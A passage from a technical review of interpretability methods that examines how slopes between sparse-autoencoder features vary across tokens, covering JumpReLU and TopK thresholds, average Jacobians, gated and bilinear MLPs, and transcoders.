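JumpReLU also produces jumps, but its features don't compete. These are the results of lowering the second pre-activation from 2.0 to 1.7 in the earlier example under different rules:

| Selection rule | Change in second feature | Change in third feature |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.3 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
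| TopK, $k = 2$ | −2.0 | +1.9 |

Under JumpReLU, a feature switches only if its own pre-activation crosses its own threshold, so a feature whose pre-activation doesn't respond to the intervention stays as it was, whatever other features do. Large changes at near-zero slopes should therefore be much rarer than in the scatter plot from TopK dictionaries. Switches are also easier to predict, because the margin is the pre-activation minus the threshold and only the feature's own prediction error matters. Li defines this margin but tested no JumpReLU dictionaries, so it is still unknown how often their features switch after an intervention.

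With TopK, $k$ affects how crowded the cutoff is. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the share of tokens with a gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% to 54%. The average rate at which rare features stayed active under paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size made little difference. In a dictionary with $k = 128$, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

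More frequent switching may not increase the error, because a higher $k$ lowers the cutoff and makes each jump smaller. Huang and colleagues note that at high $k$ the lowest selected pre-activation is often negative. When it is, features switch at zero without a jump, as under ReLU. They also describe BatchTopK, in which features compete across a batch of tokens during training but are selected by an estimated threshold at inference. Its switches at inference should therefore behave more like JumpReLU's.

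JumpReLU's jumps also make its thresholds hard to learn by gradient descent. A small change to a threshold usually has no effect on a given token, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a few tokens always lie near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of this average from pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold.

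The same reasoning gives the average effect of an upstream feature on a JumpReLU feature. Suppose each unit of the upstream feature raises the downstream pre-activation $p$ by $g$ on every token. Then the downstream feature's average activation rises at the rate

$$g\,\big[\Pr(p > \theta) + \theta f(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold and $f(\theta)$ is the density of pre-activations there. The first term is the average of the slopes over all tokens. The second comes entirely from tokens on which the feature switches, and averaging slopes misses it however many tokens go into the average. If pre-activations above the threshold tail off exponentially and exceed it by 2 on average, a threshold of 1 makes the second term half as large as the first.

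Separate thresholds don't prevent the problem with writing features back into a model, either. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, uses JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. To test whether a feature explains why a paraphrased question gets a different answer, it subtracts the difference in the feature's activation between the two versions of the question from the model's vector, along the feature's decoder direction. In control experiments, replacing the whole vector with a reconstruction had 2.4 times the variance of this method. But if the feature crossed its threshold between the two versions, the difference in activation is at least $\theta$ even if the pre-activation barely moved, so the test could exaggerate the feature's role. Using the difference in pre-activations would avoid the jump.

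## How much the slope between two features changes between inputs

A sweep holds the context fixed, so it can't show whether a pair of features would have the same slope on another token. If the slope were the same on every token, a researcher could measure each pair once and use the result as a weight for all inputs. The evidence comes from statistics on slopes over many tokens and from attempts to fit or average one linear map across inputs.

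### The same pair on different tokens

Farnik and colleagues ran JSAE pairs for three Pythia models over the first 10,000 documents of C4, a collection of web text. For each pair of features, they recorded the slope on every token where both were active, then calculated the slopes' standard deviation and mean absolute value. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean absolute value gives a relative spread, which is 0% for a slope that never changes and 100% for one that keeps its size but is positive as often as negative.

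| Model and layer | Tokens per pair (median) | Standard deviation (median) | Mean absolute slope (median) | Ratio of medians | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0087 | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 25% | 29% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 15 | 6 | 0.00026 | 0.00068 | 38% | 46% |

The ratio of medians is hard to interpret because the pair with the median standard deviation needn't be the pair with the median slope, so 25% may not be the relative spread of any typical pair. The last column uses the ratio of averages over all pairs. If both averages cover the same pairs, this ratio equals the average relative spread, weighting each pair by its mean absolute slope. By this measure, a fixed weight would usually be about the right size but often off by a third or so.

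The true spread is probably larger, because most pairs appeared on very few tokens. Each token gives slopes for only 1,024 of about a billion possible pairs. A standard deviation estimated from two tokens is usually too small. If a pair's slopes follow a normal distribution, the median estimate from two tokens is 67% of the true value, or 48% if the formula divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$. The few tokens for a rare pair may also come from the same document or a repeated phrase, in which case their contexts hardly differ.

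The statistics also exclude every token where the context switched off one of the two features, so they would miss the kind of dependence in the AND example.

The published medians and averages weight every pair equally, but common pairs may behave differently from rare ones. In Pythia-70M, the average pair appeared on 179 tokens and the median pair on 3, so the rarer half of the pairs supplied less than 1% of all recorded slopes. A circuit diagram for a randomly chosen token would mostly contain common pairs, so weighting pairs by how often they occur would make these statistics more useful.

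Some slopes change sign between inputs. Farnik and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the absolute slopes, which would equal that of the signed slopes if every pair kept its sign. The median for the absolute slopes is about a fifth lower than for the signed slopes in all three models. This fits the earlier argument about averaging over neurons, in which small slopes are most likely to change sign.

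The slope seems to vary much less for the strongest pairs. In the twelve listed examples for the contraction pair, it peaks between 0.389 and 0.399. For the "there" pair, several examples have peak slopes between 0.333 and 0.335, although the upstream feature's peak activation ranges from 0.5 to 7.6. But Farnik and colleagues chose these examples because they had the largest slopes, so the examples may understate the variation. The full distribution for a few strong pairs would show whether their slopes are that stable.

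### Slopes and activations are only weakly correlated

Farnik and colleagues expected a pair's slope to correlate with the activations of its two features. On a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, the correlations were mostly small, around 0.1. A correlation that size accounts for only 1% of the variance, so a feature's activation poorly predicts how strongly the next feature responds to it.

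Straight curves would produce a weak correlation between the slope and the upstream activation, but their slope could still change with the context. For example, in the product $v = ab$, the slope for $a$ is $b$, which is uncorrelated with $a$ if the two features vary independently.

The slope's correlation with the downstream activation is a little more informative. In the same example, if $a$ and $b$ are both exponentially distributed, the slope $b$ has a correlation of about 0.58 with the product $ab$. Correlations around 0.1 therefore suggest that few pairs behave like a simple product of two features. But a downstream feature with many other inputs could contain such a product and still show a weak correlation, because the other inputs would cause most of the variation in its activation.

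### Fitting one linear map to all inputs

An older experiment skipped slopes and asked directly whether fixed weights could predict downstream features. Logan Riggs (2023), in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, took SAEs that Jannik Brinkmann had trained before and after the MLPs of Pythia-70M, and used gradient descent to fit two kinds of model from upstream activations $u$ to downstream activations $v$:

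$$v \approx Wu \qquad\text{and}\qquad v \approx W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 u)$$

The first model has one weight per pair of features, which is the same on every token. The second is a small MLP, which can represent thresholds and interactions. Adding a ReLU to the output of either model barely changed its error.

Riggs then rescaled the two models' mean squared errors for each layer and called a downstream feature linear if the linear model's error was less than 0.001 above the MLP's.

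| Layer | Features counted as linear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.1% |

For the features that passed, Riggs fitted a second linear model with a penalty on large weights, so that each downstream feature would depend on only a few upstream ones. One feature in layer 1 came out as

$$0.26\,u_{\text{former}} + 0.23\,u_{\text{old}} + 0.10\,u_{\text{young}}$$

where the upstream features respond to the words "former", "old" and "young". The downstream feature activates on all three words, and about half as strongly on "young" as on the others. Riggs describes this as a weighted OR. However, a token is normally only one of these words, so the three upstream features would rarely be strongly active together. A sum, a maximum and a true OR would then fit the data about equally well, and the regression can't tell which one the MLP computes.

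The formula for another feature was 0.68 times the activation of a feature for words like "said", minus 0.21 times the activation of a feature for "said" shortly after a quotation. Riggs reads this as "said" AND NOT after a quotation. The second term only cancels the first if the second feature is more than three times as active as the first. If both had an activation of 5, the formula would give 2.35 instead of 0. So whether these weights work as a logical rule depends on how active the two features usually are.

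### Why the percentages are weaker than they look

The percentages are shares of features, and a few features can account for most of the nonlinearity. Layer 5 had the highest share of linear features, but it was also one of the two layers where the small MLP improved most on the linear model overall. One feature there had an error gap of 1.56, more than a hundred times the next largest. Riggs also looked at the five worst features in each layer. In layers 1 to 4, half of them were what Riggs calls outlier features, which typically have very high activations on the first few tokens of a text or on its first full stop or line break.

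Riggs acknowledges that the cutoff of 0.001 was also arbitrary, and suggests adding noise to a layer's activations and setting the cutoff at an error too small to affect the language model's predictions.

Rare features pass this cutoff almost automatically, and SAE features are usually rare. Suppose a downstream feature is active on one token in 2,000, always with an activation of 1. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.0005. The best linear model can't do worse than that on the data used to fit it, so the feature counts as linear whatever function produces it. The rescaling changes the exact numbers, but the problem remains. Dividing each feature's error by its own variance would help.

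A small gap doesn't mean either model predicts the feature well, since both could have equally large errors. A commenter asked whether Riggs had measured the errors on held-out tokens, which would matter for comparing models of different sizes.

The weights are also correlational, as Riggs notes. If two upstream features usually appear together and only one affects the downstream feature, a regression with a penalty on the weights may split the weight between them or give most of it to the wrong one. Changing the features one at a time would separate their effects.

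Riggs's check on attention shows that a good linear fit can be misleading. Attention can bring in information from every earlier token, but a linear map from the current token's features alone also seemed to predict many features of its output. Attention may mostly use the current token for those features. They may also have been too rare for bad predictions to show up much in the error, or the current token may correlate with the earlier ones. The same explanations could apply to the MLP results.

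### The average slope as a single weight

Averaging the slope over many tokens gives another candidate for a permanent weight. Unlike a regression weight, each slope in the average describes the effect of changing one feature with the others fixed. In a GPT-2-style MLP the average is easy to compute, because the weights in the chain-rule formula are constants and only $\phi'$ varies:

$$\bar{J}_{ij} = \sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\;\overline{\phi'(z_\ell)}\;r_{\ell j}$$

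Here $\overline{\phi'(z_\ell)}$ is neuron $\ell$'s average derivative. If the average is taken over all tokens, one number per neuron is enough to compute the weight between every pair of features, including pairs that were never active together. But these weights may be wrong for tokens where both features are active, because the neurons' derivatives there may differ from their averages.

For some inputs, the average slope and the least-squares regression slope are the same number. The result is known as Stein's lemma. In the one-dimensional form that *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) uses, $z$ is a standard normal variable and $g$ is a smooth function of it. The normal density $p$ has the special property that $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)$, so integration by parts gives

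$$\mathbb{E}[g'(z)] = \int g'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = -\int g(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \int z\,g(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)]$$

as long as $g$ doesn't grow so fast that the boundary terms matter. The left side is the average slope. The right side is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, because $z$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The slope of $g(z) = z^3$ is $3z^2$, which is 0 at the origin and 12 at $z = 2$, and averages 3 when $z$ is standard normal. The least-squares slope, the average of $z^4$, is also 3, but the line explains only 60% of the variance. For $g(z) = z^2$, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 0, even though $z$ completely determines the output. The two slopes are equal by Stein's lemma, but they can still describe the function poorly.

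The lemma extends to multiple inputs. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) states it for independent normal inputs and gives a version for other distributions. For a general density $p$, the factor $-z$ becomes the score, the derivative of $\log p$. The result involves a straight-line fit because the score of a normal distribution is a straight line. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the average Jacobian differs systematically from the least-squares map when the inputs aren't normal.

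SAE activations are a long way from normal. They are never negative, and each feature is exactly zero on most tokens. Suppose an upstream feature is 0 on 99% of tokens and 2 on the rest, and the downstream feature is $v = \text{ReLU}(u - 1)$. There are now three plausible weights:

| Weight | Value | Predicted effect of raising $u$ from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope over all tokens | 0.01 | 0.02 |
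| Average slope over tokens where $u$ is active | 1 | 2 |
| Least-squares slope | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the regression gives the true effect, which is 1. Its line is the secant between "off" and "on" because those are the only two points in the data. The average over all tokens mostly measures how rare the feature is. The average over active tokens is correct for small changes to an active feature, but it doesn't account for the threshold.

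This example favors the regression because there is only one upstream feature. With thousands of correlated features, the regression's weights have the same problem as Riggs's. A researcher could get the correct effect without a regression by removing the feature on many tokens and averaging the measured changes.

### The Jacobian lens

The most prominent use of an average Jacobian covers many layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vector at some layer into a ranked list of words. It works as follows:

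1. On each of 1,000 prompts, compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at the chosen layer to the residual stream at or near the end of the model, for the same token and all later tokens.
2. Average these Jacobians over tokens and prompts to get one matrix per layer.
3. Multiply the internal vector by this matrix, then apply the model's usual final step for turning a vector into scores for words.

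Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts to isolate a model's general tendency to express a concept. They say the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes this tendency with the particular use of the concept in that prompt, so they treat the dependence on context as something to remove.

The resulting directions affect the model's output. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping the lens direction for its choice with the direction for another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough to outperform two older kinds of lens at finding intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

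However, the average Jacobian approximates the rest of the model poorly. Through most of the network, it predicted the next word worse than the logit lens, which skips all the remaining layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because they want their lens to reveal intermediate concepts. But it means the success of their lens is not evidence that the later layers are close to linear.

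*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines when such an average is informative. The average is about as large as the individual Jacobians if they agree across prompts, but smaller if they point in different directions and cancel. Wang and Reid measured size on a scale where the identity matrix scores 1. In Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times, Jacobians for single prompts scored about 1.3 to 1.5 near the target layer, and the average over one block scored 1.24. Over more than 48 layers, the average fell to between 0.13 and 0.3.

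An average Jacobian can carry some information even when the Jacobians being averaged mostly cancel. In the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B, the average Jacobian over 39 layers predicted the model's top next word only 2% of the time. Yet on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, it carried the concept "Italy" to the target layer. Wang and Reid attribute this to a small number of meaningful directions that stay consistent across prompts after most others have diverged.

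The good agreement over one block is limited evidence about MLPs, because the skip path is the same on every prompt and would score 1 by itself. Subtracting the skip path first would give a fairer test, and the same comparison would work for feature pairs. Dividing the absolute value of the average slope by the average absolute slope gives 1 for a pair whose slope never changes sign, and close to 0 for a pair whose positive and negative slopes nearly cancel.

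### Does a feature have the same effect on the output everywhere?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured context dependence through interventions instead of derivatives. They used three kinds of SAE on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts where it was active and ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature. The difference in logits between the two runs is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. They compared the directions of these vectors across contexts.

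The study covered two groups of features. Those in the first group were active on nearly all examples of a task such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The second group came from a test of factual knowledge, in which editing the features should change the country a model associates with a city without changing other facts about the city.

Very few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. In the first group, 80 of the 239 selections could be classified. Of those, 3 had a single direction and 74 were diffuse. In the second group, 10,632 features had enough data across the three SAEs. Of those, 25 had a single direction, and about 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

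For example, a feature that helps a model copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its role is the same in both prompts, but no fixed list of output effects could describe that role.

These results are strong evidence against using one direction to predict a feature's effect on the output, at least for these features, but much weaker evidence about a single MLP. Removing a feature always changes the vector at layer 12 along the same decoder direction, so any difference in the direction of its effect on the output arises in later layers. These include attention and normalization, which could make the effects depend on context even if every MLP were linear. Hoang and colleagues note that a feature with diffuse effects on the logits may have simple effects close to the layer where they removed it.

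The slope statistics from Pythia suggest this is possible. Suppose the slopes from one upstream feature to the active downstream features each have a relative spread $r$ across contexts and vary independently. If two tokens have the same active downstream features, the cosine similarity between the upstream feature's effects at the two tokens is about $1/(1+r^2)$. That gives 0.92 for a spread of 30% and 0.83 for 46%, so the effects would point in nearly the same direction. The estimate is optimistic because the measured spreads are probably too low and different tokens usually have different active downstream features.

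Hoang and colleagues propose repeating their analysis at successive layers to find where the effects spread out. Applying it to the output of the first MLP after the intervention, with attention held fixed, would directly measure how much that MLP's response depends on context. The analysis would also need to compare effect sizes, because their classification considers only direction, and a feature whose effect doubled between contexts could still count as perfectly consistent.

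## Gated MLPs, where one feature can set another's slope

The published sweeps and scatter plots all come from Pythia models, whose MLPs are ungated. Most recent open models use gated MLPs, usually SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use SwiGLU.

Gemma models use GeGLU, a variant of SwiGLU that replaces SiLU with GELU. In both, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so one upstream feature can directly set the slope of another.

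### The two terms of a gated slope

Each gated neuron $\ell$ has two weight vectors on its input side. The dot product of the MLP's input with the first is the gate reading $g_\ell$, and with the second the up reading $h_\ell$. The neuron's output is

$$a_\ell = \phi(g_\ell)\,h_\ell$$

where $\phi$ is SiLU or GELU, both nearly linear for large positive readings.

Now raise upstream feature $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. The gate reading changes by $r^{\text{gate}}_{\ell j}\,\delta$ and the up reading by $r^{\text{up}}_{\ell j}\,\delta$, where each in-weight is the dot product of one of the neuron's weight vectors with the feature's decoder column. The product rule then gives two terms per neuron:

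$$J_{ij} = \sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\left[\phi'(g_\ell)\,h_\ell\,r^{\text{gate}}_{\ell j} + \phi(g_\ell)\,r^{\text{up}}_{\ell j}\right]$$

The first term is the effect through the gate, scaled by the up reading $h_\ell$. The second is the effect through the up path, scaled by the gate's output $\phi(g_\ell)$. In an ungated layer, only $\phi'$ depends on the token, and it stays within narrow limits. In a gated layer, $\phi(g_\ell)$ and $h_\ell$ have no upper limit, so neither does the slope.

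Suppose feature A affects only the up reading of one SwiGLU neuron, with an in-weight of 0.5, and the neuron's out-weight is 0.1. The slope from A is then $0.05\,\phi(g)$:

| Gate reading | Gate output | Slope from A |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.196 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0.400 |

Doubling the gate reading from 4 to 8 doubles the slope. If feature B feeds the gate with an in-weight of 1, raising B by 4 does this without any change in A. The curve against A is still straight in every row. A gated neuron computes a product like this directly, while an ungated MLP needs several neurons to approximate one.

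The slope in the first row is negative because SiLU dips slightly below zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a real example, a neuron in OLMo-7B that mostly pushes against predicting the word "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate reading is slightly negative, so it pushes towards "again".

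Averaging over neurons also steadies a gated slope less. Take the earlier example of 100 neurons that all push the downstream feature in the same direction. If every reading independently follows a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ is GELU, the slopes across contexts are:

| Connection | Mean slope | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Gated, through the up path | 0.28 | 0.059 |
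| Gated, through the gate | 0 | 0.067 |

The spread relative to the mean rises from 9% to 21% for the up path. A connection through the gate has no usual sign, because the up reading is negative as often as it is positive. Real readings aren't independent normal variables, so these figures only indicate the direction of the difference.

### Which directions a gated neuron responds to

If an upstream feature feeds both the gate and up readings of a gated neuron, the neuron's output is a nonlinear function of that feature. Where the gate is well above zero, changing the feature by $s$ adds a term $r^{\text{gate}} r^{\text{up}} s^2$ to the output.

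Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 gated models and found that the gate and up vectors are close to orthogonal in most neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron's gate responds when the next word should be a verb, and its up and output vectors both correspond to the word "review". The neuron strengthens a prediction of "review" only if a verb is expected. They call this type conditional enrichment, and by their fairly permissive cutoff, it makes up roughly a fifth of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B.

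Orthogonal weights don't guarantee unrelated features, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that one feature often sets another's slope. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet a feature along (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with both. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that use both readings to check for a single concept. One promotes the word "well" when both readings indicate that "well" is likely. They chose these neurons for being easy to interpret, and all come from the last layers, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

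In such a neuron, the context may matter less, but the output is no longer linear in the feature's activation. If one feature supplies both readings and the gate is well above zero, the output is proportional to the square of the feature's activation. For example, if the output is $s^2$ and the activation $s$ is 3, the slope is 6. A linear estimate using that slope gives a drop of 18 when the feature is removed, but the true drop is 9.

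Shabalin and Piotrowski examined what happens when a gated neuron is strongly active. The gate reading is then usually positive and large, so $\phi(g) \approx g$ and $\phi'(g) \approx 1$. The neuron is approximately bilinear, meaning that its output is close to $gh$, which is linear in each reading when the other is fixed. Its gradient with respect to the MLP's input is

$$\nabla_x a \approx h\,W_{\text{gate}} + g\,W_{\text{up}}$$

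where $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are the neuron's own weight vectors. If the two readings are similar in size, the gradient points along up plus gate when $h$ is positive, and along up minus gate when $h$ is negative. The two cases are about equally common. Shabalin and Piotrowski averaged the direction over strong activations for 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the averages roughly matched the prediction. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its output.

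The same two directions appear in an identity for products:

$$gh = \tfrac14(g+h)^2 - \tfrac14(g-h)^2$$

The slope can still change along a fixed input direction. When $g = h$, the output is $(g + h)^2/4$, so its slope with respect to $g + h$ is 2 when $g + h = 4$ and 4 when $g + h = 8$.

Trained models seem to depend on the range where the gate is nearly linear. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's response to large positive inputs made trained SwiGLU models perform worse at both sizes tested. However, models trained from the start with a gate that peaks and then declines learned almost as well, so training can work without this range.

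### Bilinear layers, where the function is exactly quadratic

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity, so each neuron's output is exactly $g_\ell h_\ell$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied such layers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* because the weights give the interactions between features directly.

Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer reduces performance only slightly. Six-layer models trained on simple stories needed 6% less data to reach the same loss with SwiGLU than with bilinear layers, but the two performed about equally for the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the nonlinearity during fine-tuning. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the weights, so this doesn't show that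 the original layers were nearly bilinear.

Without biases, the pre-activation of downstream feature $i$ is a quadratic form in the upstream activations:

$$p_i = \sum_{j,m} Q_{jm}\,u_j u_m, \qquad Q_{jm} = \tfrac12\sum_\ell w_{i\ell}\left(r^{\text{gate}}_{\ell j}\,r^{\text{up}}_{\ell m} + r^{\text{up}}_{\ell j}\,r^{\text{gate}}_{\ell m}\right)$$

$Q$ is the interaction matrix for feature $i$. It depends only on weights, and the slope follows from it:

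$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial u_j} = 2\sum_m Q_{jm}\,u_m$$

The slope is a weighted sum of the upstream activations on the token. A nonzero diagonal entry $Q_{jj}$ makes the output curve as feature $j$ changes, and the other entries in its row make the slope depend on the other features' activations. Without biases, doubling every upstream activation doubles every slope. Only biases in the layer or the upstream decoder can add a part to the slope that is the same on every token.

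Summing slope times activation over all upstream features gives exactly $2p_i$, twice the quantity we want to explain, so Arora and colleagues halve the derivatives at each product when they trace circuits through gated neurons.

With thousands of features, $Q$ is too large to inspect entry by entry. Pearce and colleagues instead write the interaction matrix in terms of the MLP's input vector $x$ and split it into eigenvectors $v_k$, which are orthogonal directions of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

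$$p_i = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k \cdot x)^2$$

If one eigenvector dominates, the slope from feature $j$ is about $2\lambda\,(v \cdot x)(v \cdot d_j)$. The slope then depends on context only through $v \cdot x$, so the slopes from all upstream features stay in fixed proportion to one another. A researcher could replace the separate slope for each pair at each token with one fixed weight per pair and one number per token.

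Pearce and colleagues tested how well a few eigenvectors predict a downstream feature's activation in three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. On tokens where the feature was active, predictions from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with its activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features, which corresponds to at least 56% of the variance.

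These results also depend on the dictionary. When Pearce and colleagues trained an SAE 16 times as long, the average correlation with the two-eigenvector prediction rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

### A circuit for "not good"

The clearest example is a downstream feature in the fourth layer of the six-layer story model, which Pearce and colleagues call the not-good feature. It activates on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its largest interactions are between upstream features for negation and upstream features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the feature needs both, much like a logical AND. After a negation, the circuit changes the prediction from "bad" to "good".

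The interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Let $s$ be the strength of the negative sentiment and $n$ the strength of the negation. If their directions are orthogonal and each lies halfway between the two eigenvectors (a simplification), then

$$p = 0.31(s+n)^2 - 0.33(s-n)^2 = 1.28\,sn - 0.02\,s^2 - 0.02\,n^2$$

With only one of the two present, the squares nearly cancel. With both present, the first square dominates.

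| Sentiment $s$ | Negation $n$ | Pre-activation | Slope from sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 2.52 |

Sentiment would appear to have almost no effect on this feature if we measured the slope without a negation, and a strong effect if we measured it with one. Neither slope would show that the effect depends on the negation. In the second row, the slopes from sentiment and negation are both 1.24, so a diagram would show two separate strong edges. Together, these slopes predict that removing both features lowers the pre-activation by 2.48, twice the true drop of 1.24.

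Changing one feature at a time would not reveal the problem. In the second row, the slope predicts a change of −1.24 when sentiment falls by 1, and the true change is −1.26. The pair would lie almost exactly on the diagonal of a scatter plot like the one Farnik and colleagues made, and its curve would look straight.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. The two eigenvectors also describe the feature only partly. Their correlation with its activation is 0.66 when the feature is active and 0.76 when the activation is large.

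### The missing sweep on a gated model

No one appears to have published a sweep or scatter plot of feature pairs across a single gated MLP, or a JSAE trained on one. Farnik and colleagues name gated MLPs as a limitation of their method but expect the extension to be fairly easy. Fillingham and colleagues extended the JSAE Jacobian to include the skip path, but kept an ungated MLP. Li used only Pythia models. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied gated models, but they tested whether transcoders match the MLP's local behavior by comparing only derivatives, not the effects of interventions.

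Computing the slopes should indeed be easy. For the active features, the formula becomes

$$J^{\text{active}} = W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{active}}\,W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{diag}(\phi'(g)\odot h)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(\phi(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\right]W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{active}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the weight matrices now cover all neurons. This takes four matrix multiplications instead of three. It is less clear that a small slope would still be good evidence of a missing connection, since a gate that is closed on one token may be wide open on another.

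A sweep on a gated model could still find mostly straight curves. Suppose a feature has in-weights of 0.04 on both readings of a neuron, and both readings are 2. Raising the feature by 2.5 moves each reading to 2.1, and the approximate output $gh$ rises from 4 to 4.41, close to the 4.40 expected from the initial slope. So a sweep alone might not distinguish a gated layer from an ungated one. Measuring the same pair's slope in many contexts, and changing two input features together, would be more informative.

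### Does gating make sparse descriptions harder?

A commenter on the forum post announcing JSAEs asked whether the method would work as well on gated models. The commenter cited evidence that transcoders do worse on these models and suggested that the greater capacity of gated neurons might prevent both methods from finding sparse connections.

The cited evidence comes from an appendix to *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of dictionaries for Gemma 2. Replacing the 2B model's MLPs with transcoders increased its loss more than using SAEs on the MLP outputs did at the same sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues had found that transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, none of which have gated MLPs.

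Gating is only one possible explanation for the reversal. The appendix mentions it, alongside model size, as an example of how newer architectures differ. It also lists three other explanations: JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, one of the implementations may contain errors, or other training details may favor SAEs. The earlier comparison may also have favored transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods.

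Even if gating harms transcoders, it may not harm JSAEs in the same way. A transcoder has to approximate the gated layer's products with its own simpler neurons, while a JSAE pair keeps the original MLP and only reconstructs its input and output vectors. Any harm might instead appear as more large slopes, or as slopes that change more between tokens. A fair test would be to train JSAEs on models that differ only in their MLPs. Pearce and colleagues have already trained small models on stories with bilinear and SwiGLU layers, so adding an ungated GELU version would take little computation.

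## Transcoders and whether their slopes match the MLP's

A JSAE pair keeps the original MLP, so the slope between two of its features can still change from token to token. Dunefsky and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder, whose features connect to one another with constant slopes. These slopes describe the language model only if the transcoder computes its outputs the same way the MLP does, but ordinary training optimizes only for matching the MLP's outputs and keeping few features active.

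### Moving the nonlinearity into the features

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues has the same form as a ReLU SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. Each feature has one threshold, above which it adds a fixed vector (its decoder column), scaled by its activation, to the prediction.

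Now take an upstream feature $j$ in one layer's transcoder and a downstream feature $i$ in a later layer's. With an activation of $z_j$, the upstream feature writes $z_j d_j$ into the residual stream, and the downstream feature reads the residual stream with its encoder row $e_i$. The direct contribution to the downstream pre-activation is therefore

$$z_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i)$$

The activation $z_j$ depends on the input, but the dot product depends only on weights. If the dot product is 0.4, an upstream activation of 2.5 adds 1.0 to the downstream pre-activation in every context. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the activation and the slope both depend on the input.

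The slope is constant because the direct path between the two features doesn't pass through an MLP. If there is an MLP between their layers, its effect counts as a separate path through that layer's transcoder features. The nonlinearity is now in each feature's ReLU, which determines whether the feature is active, so a constant slope into the pre-activation doesn't rule out threshold errors.

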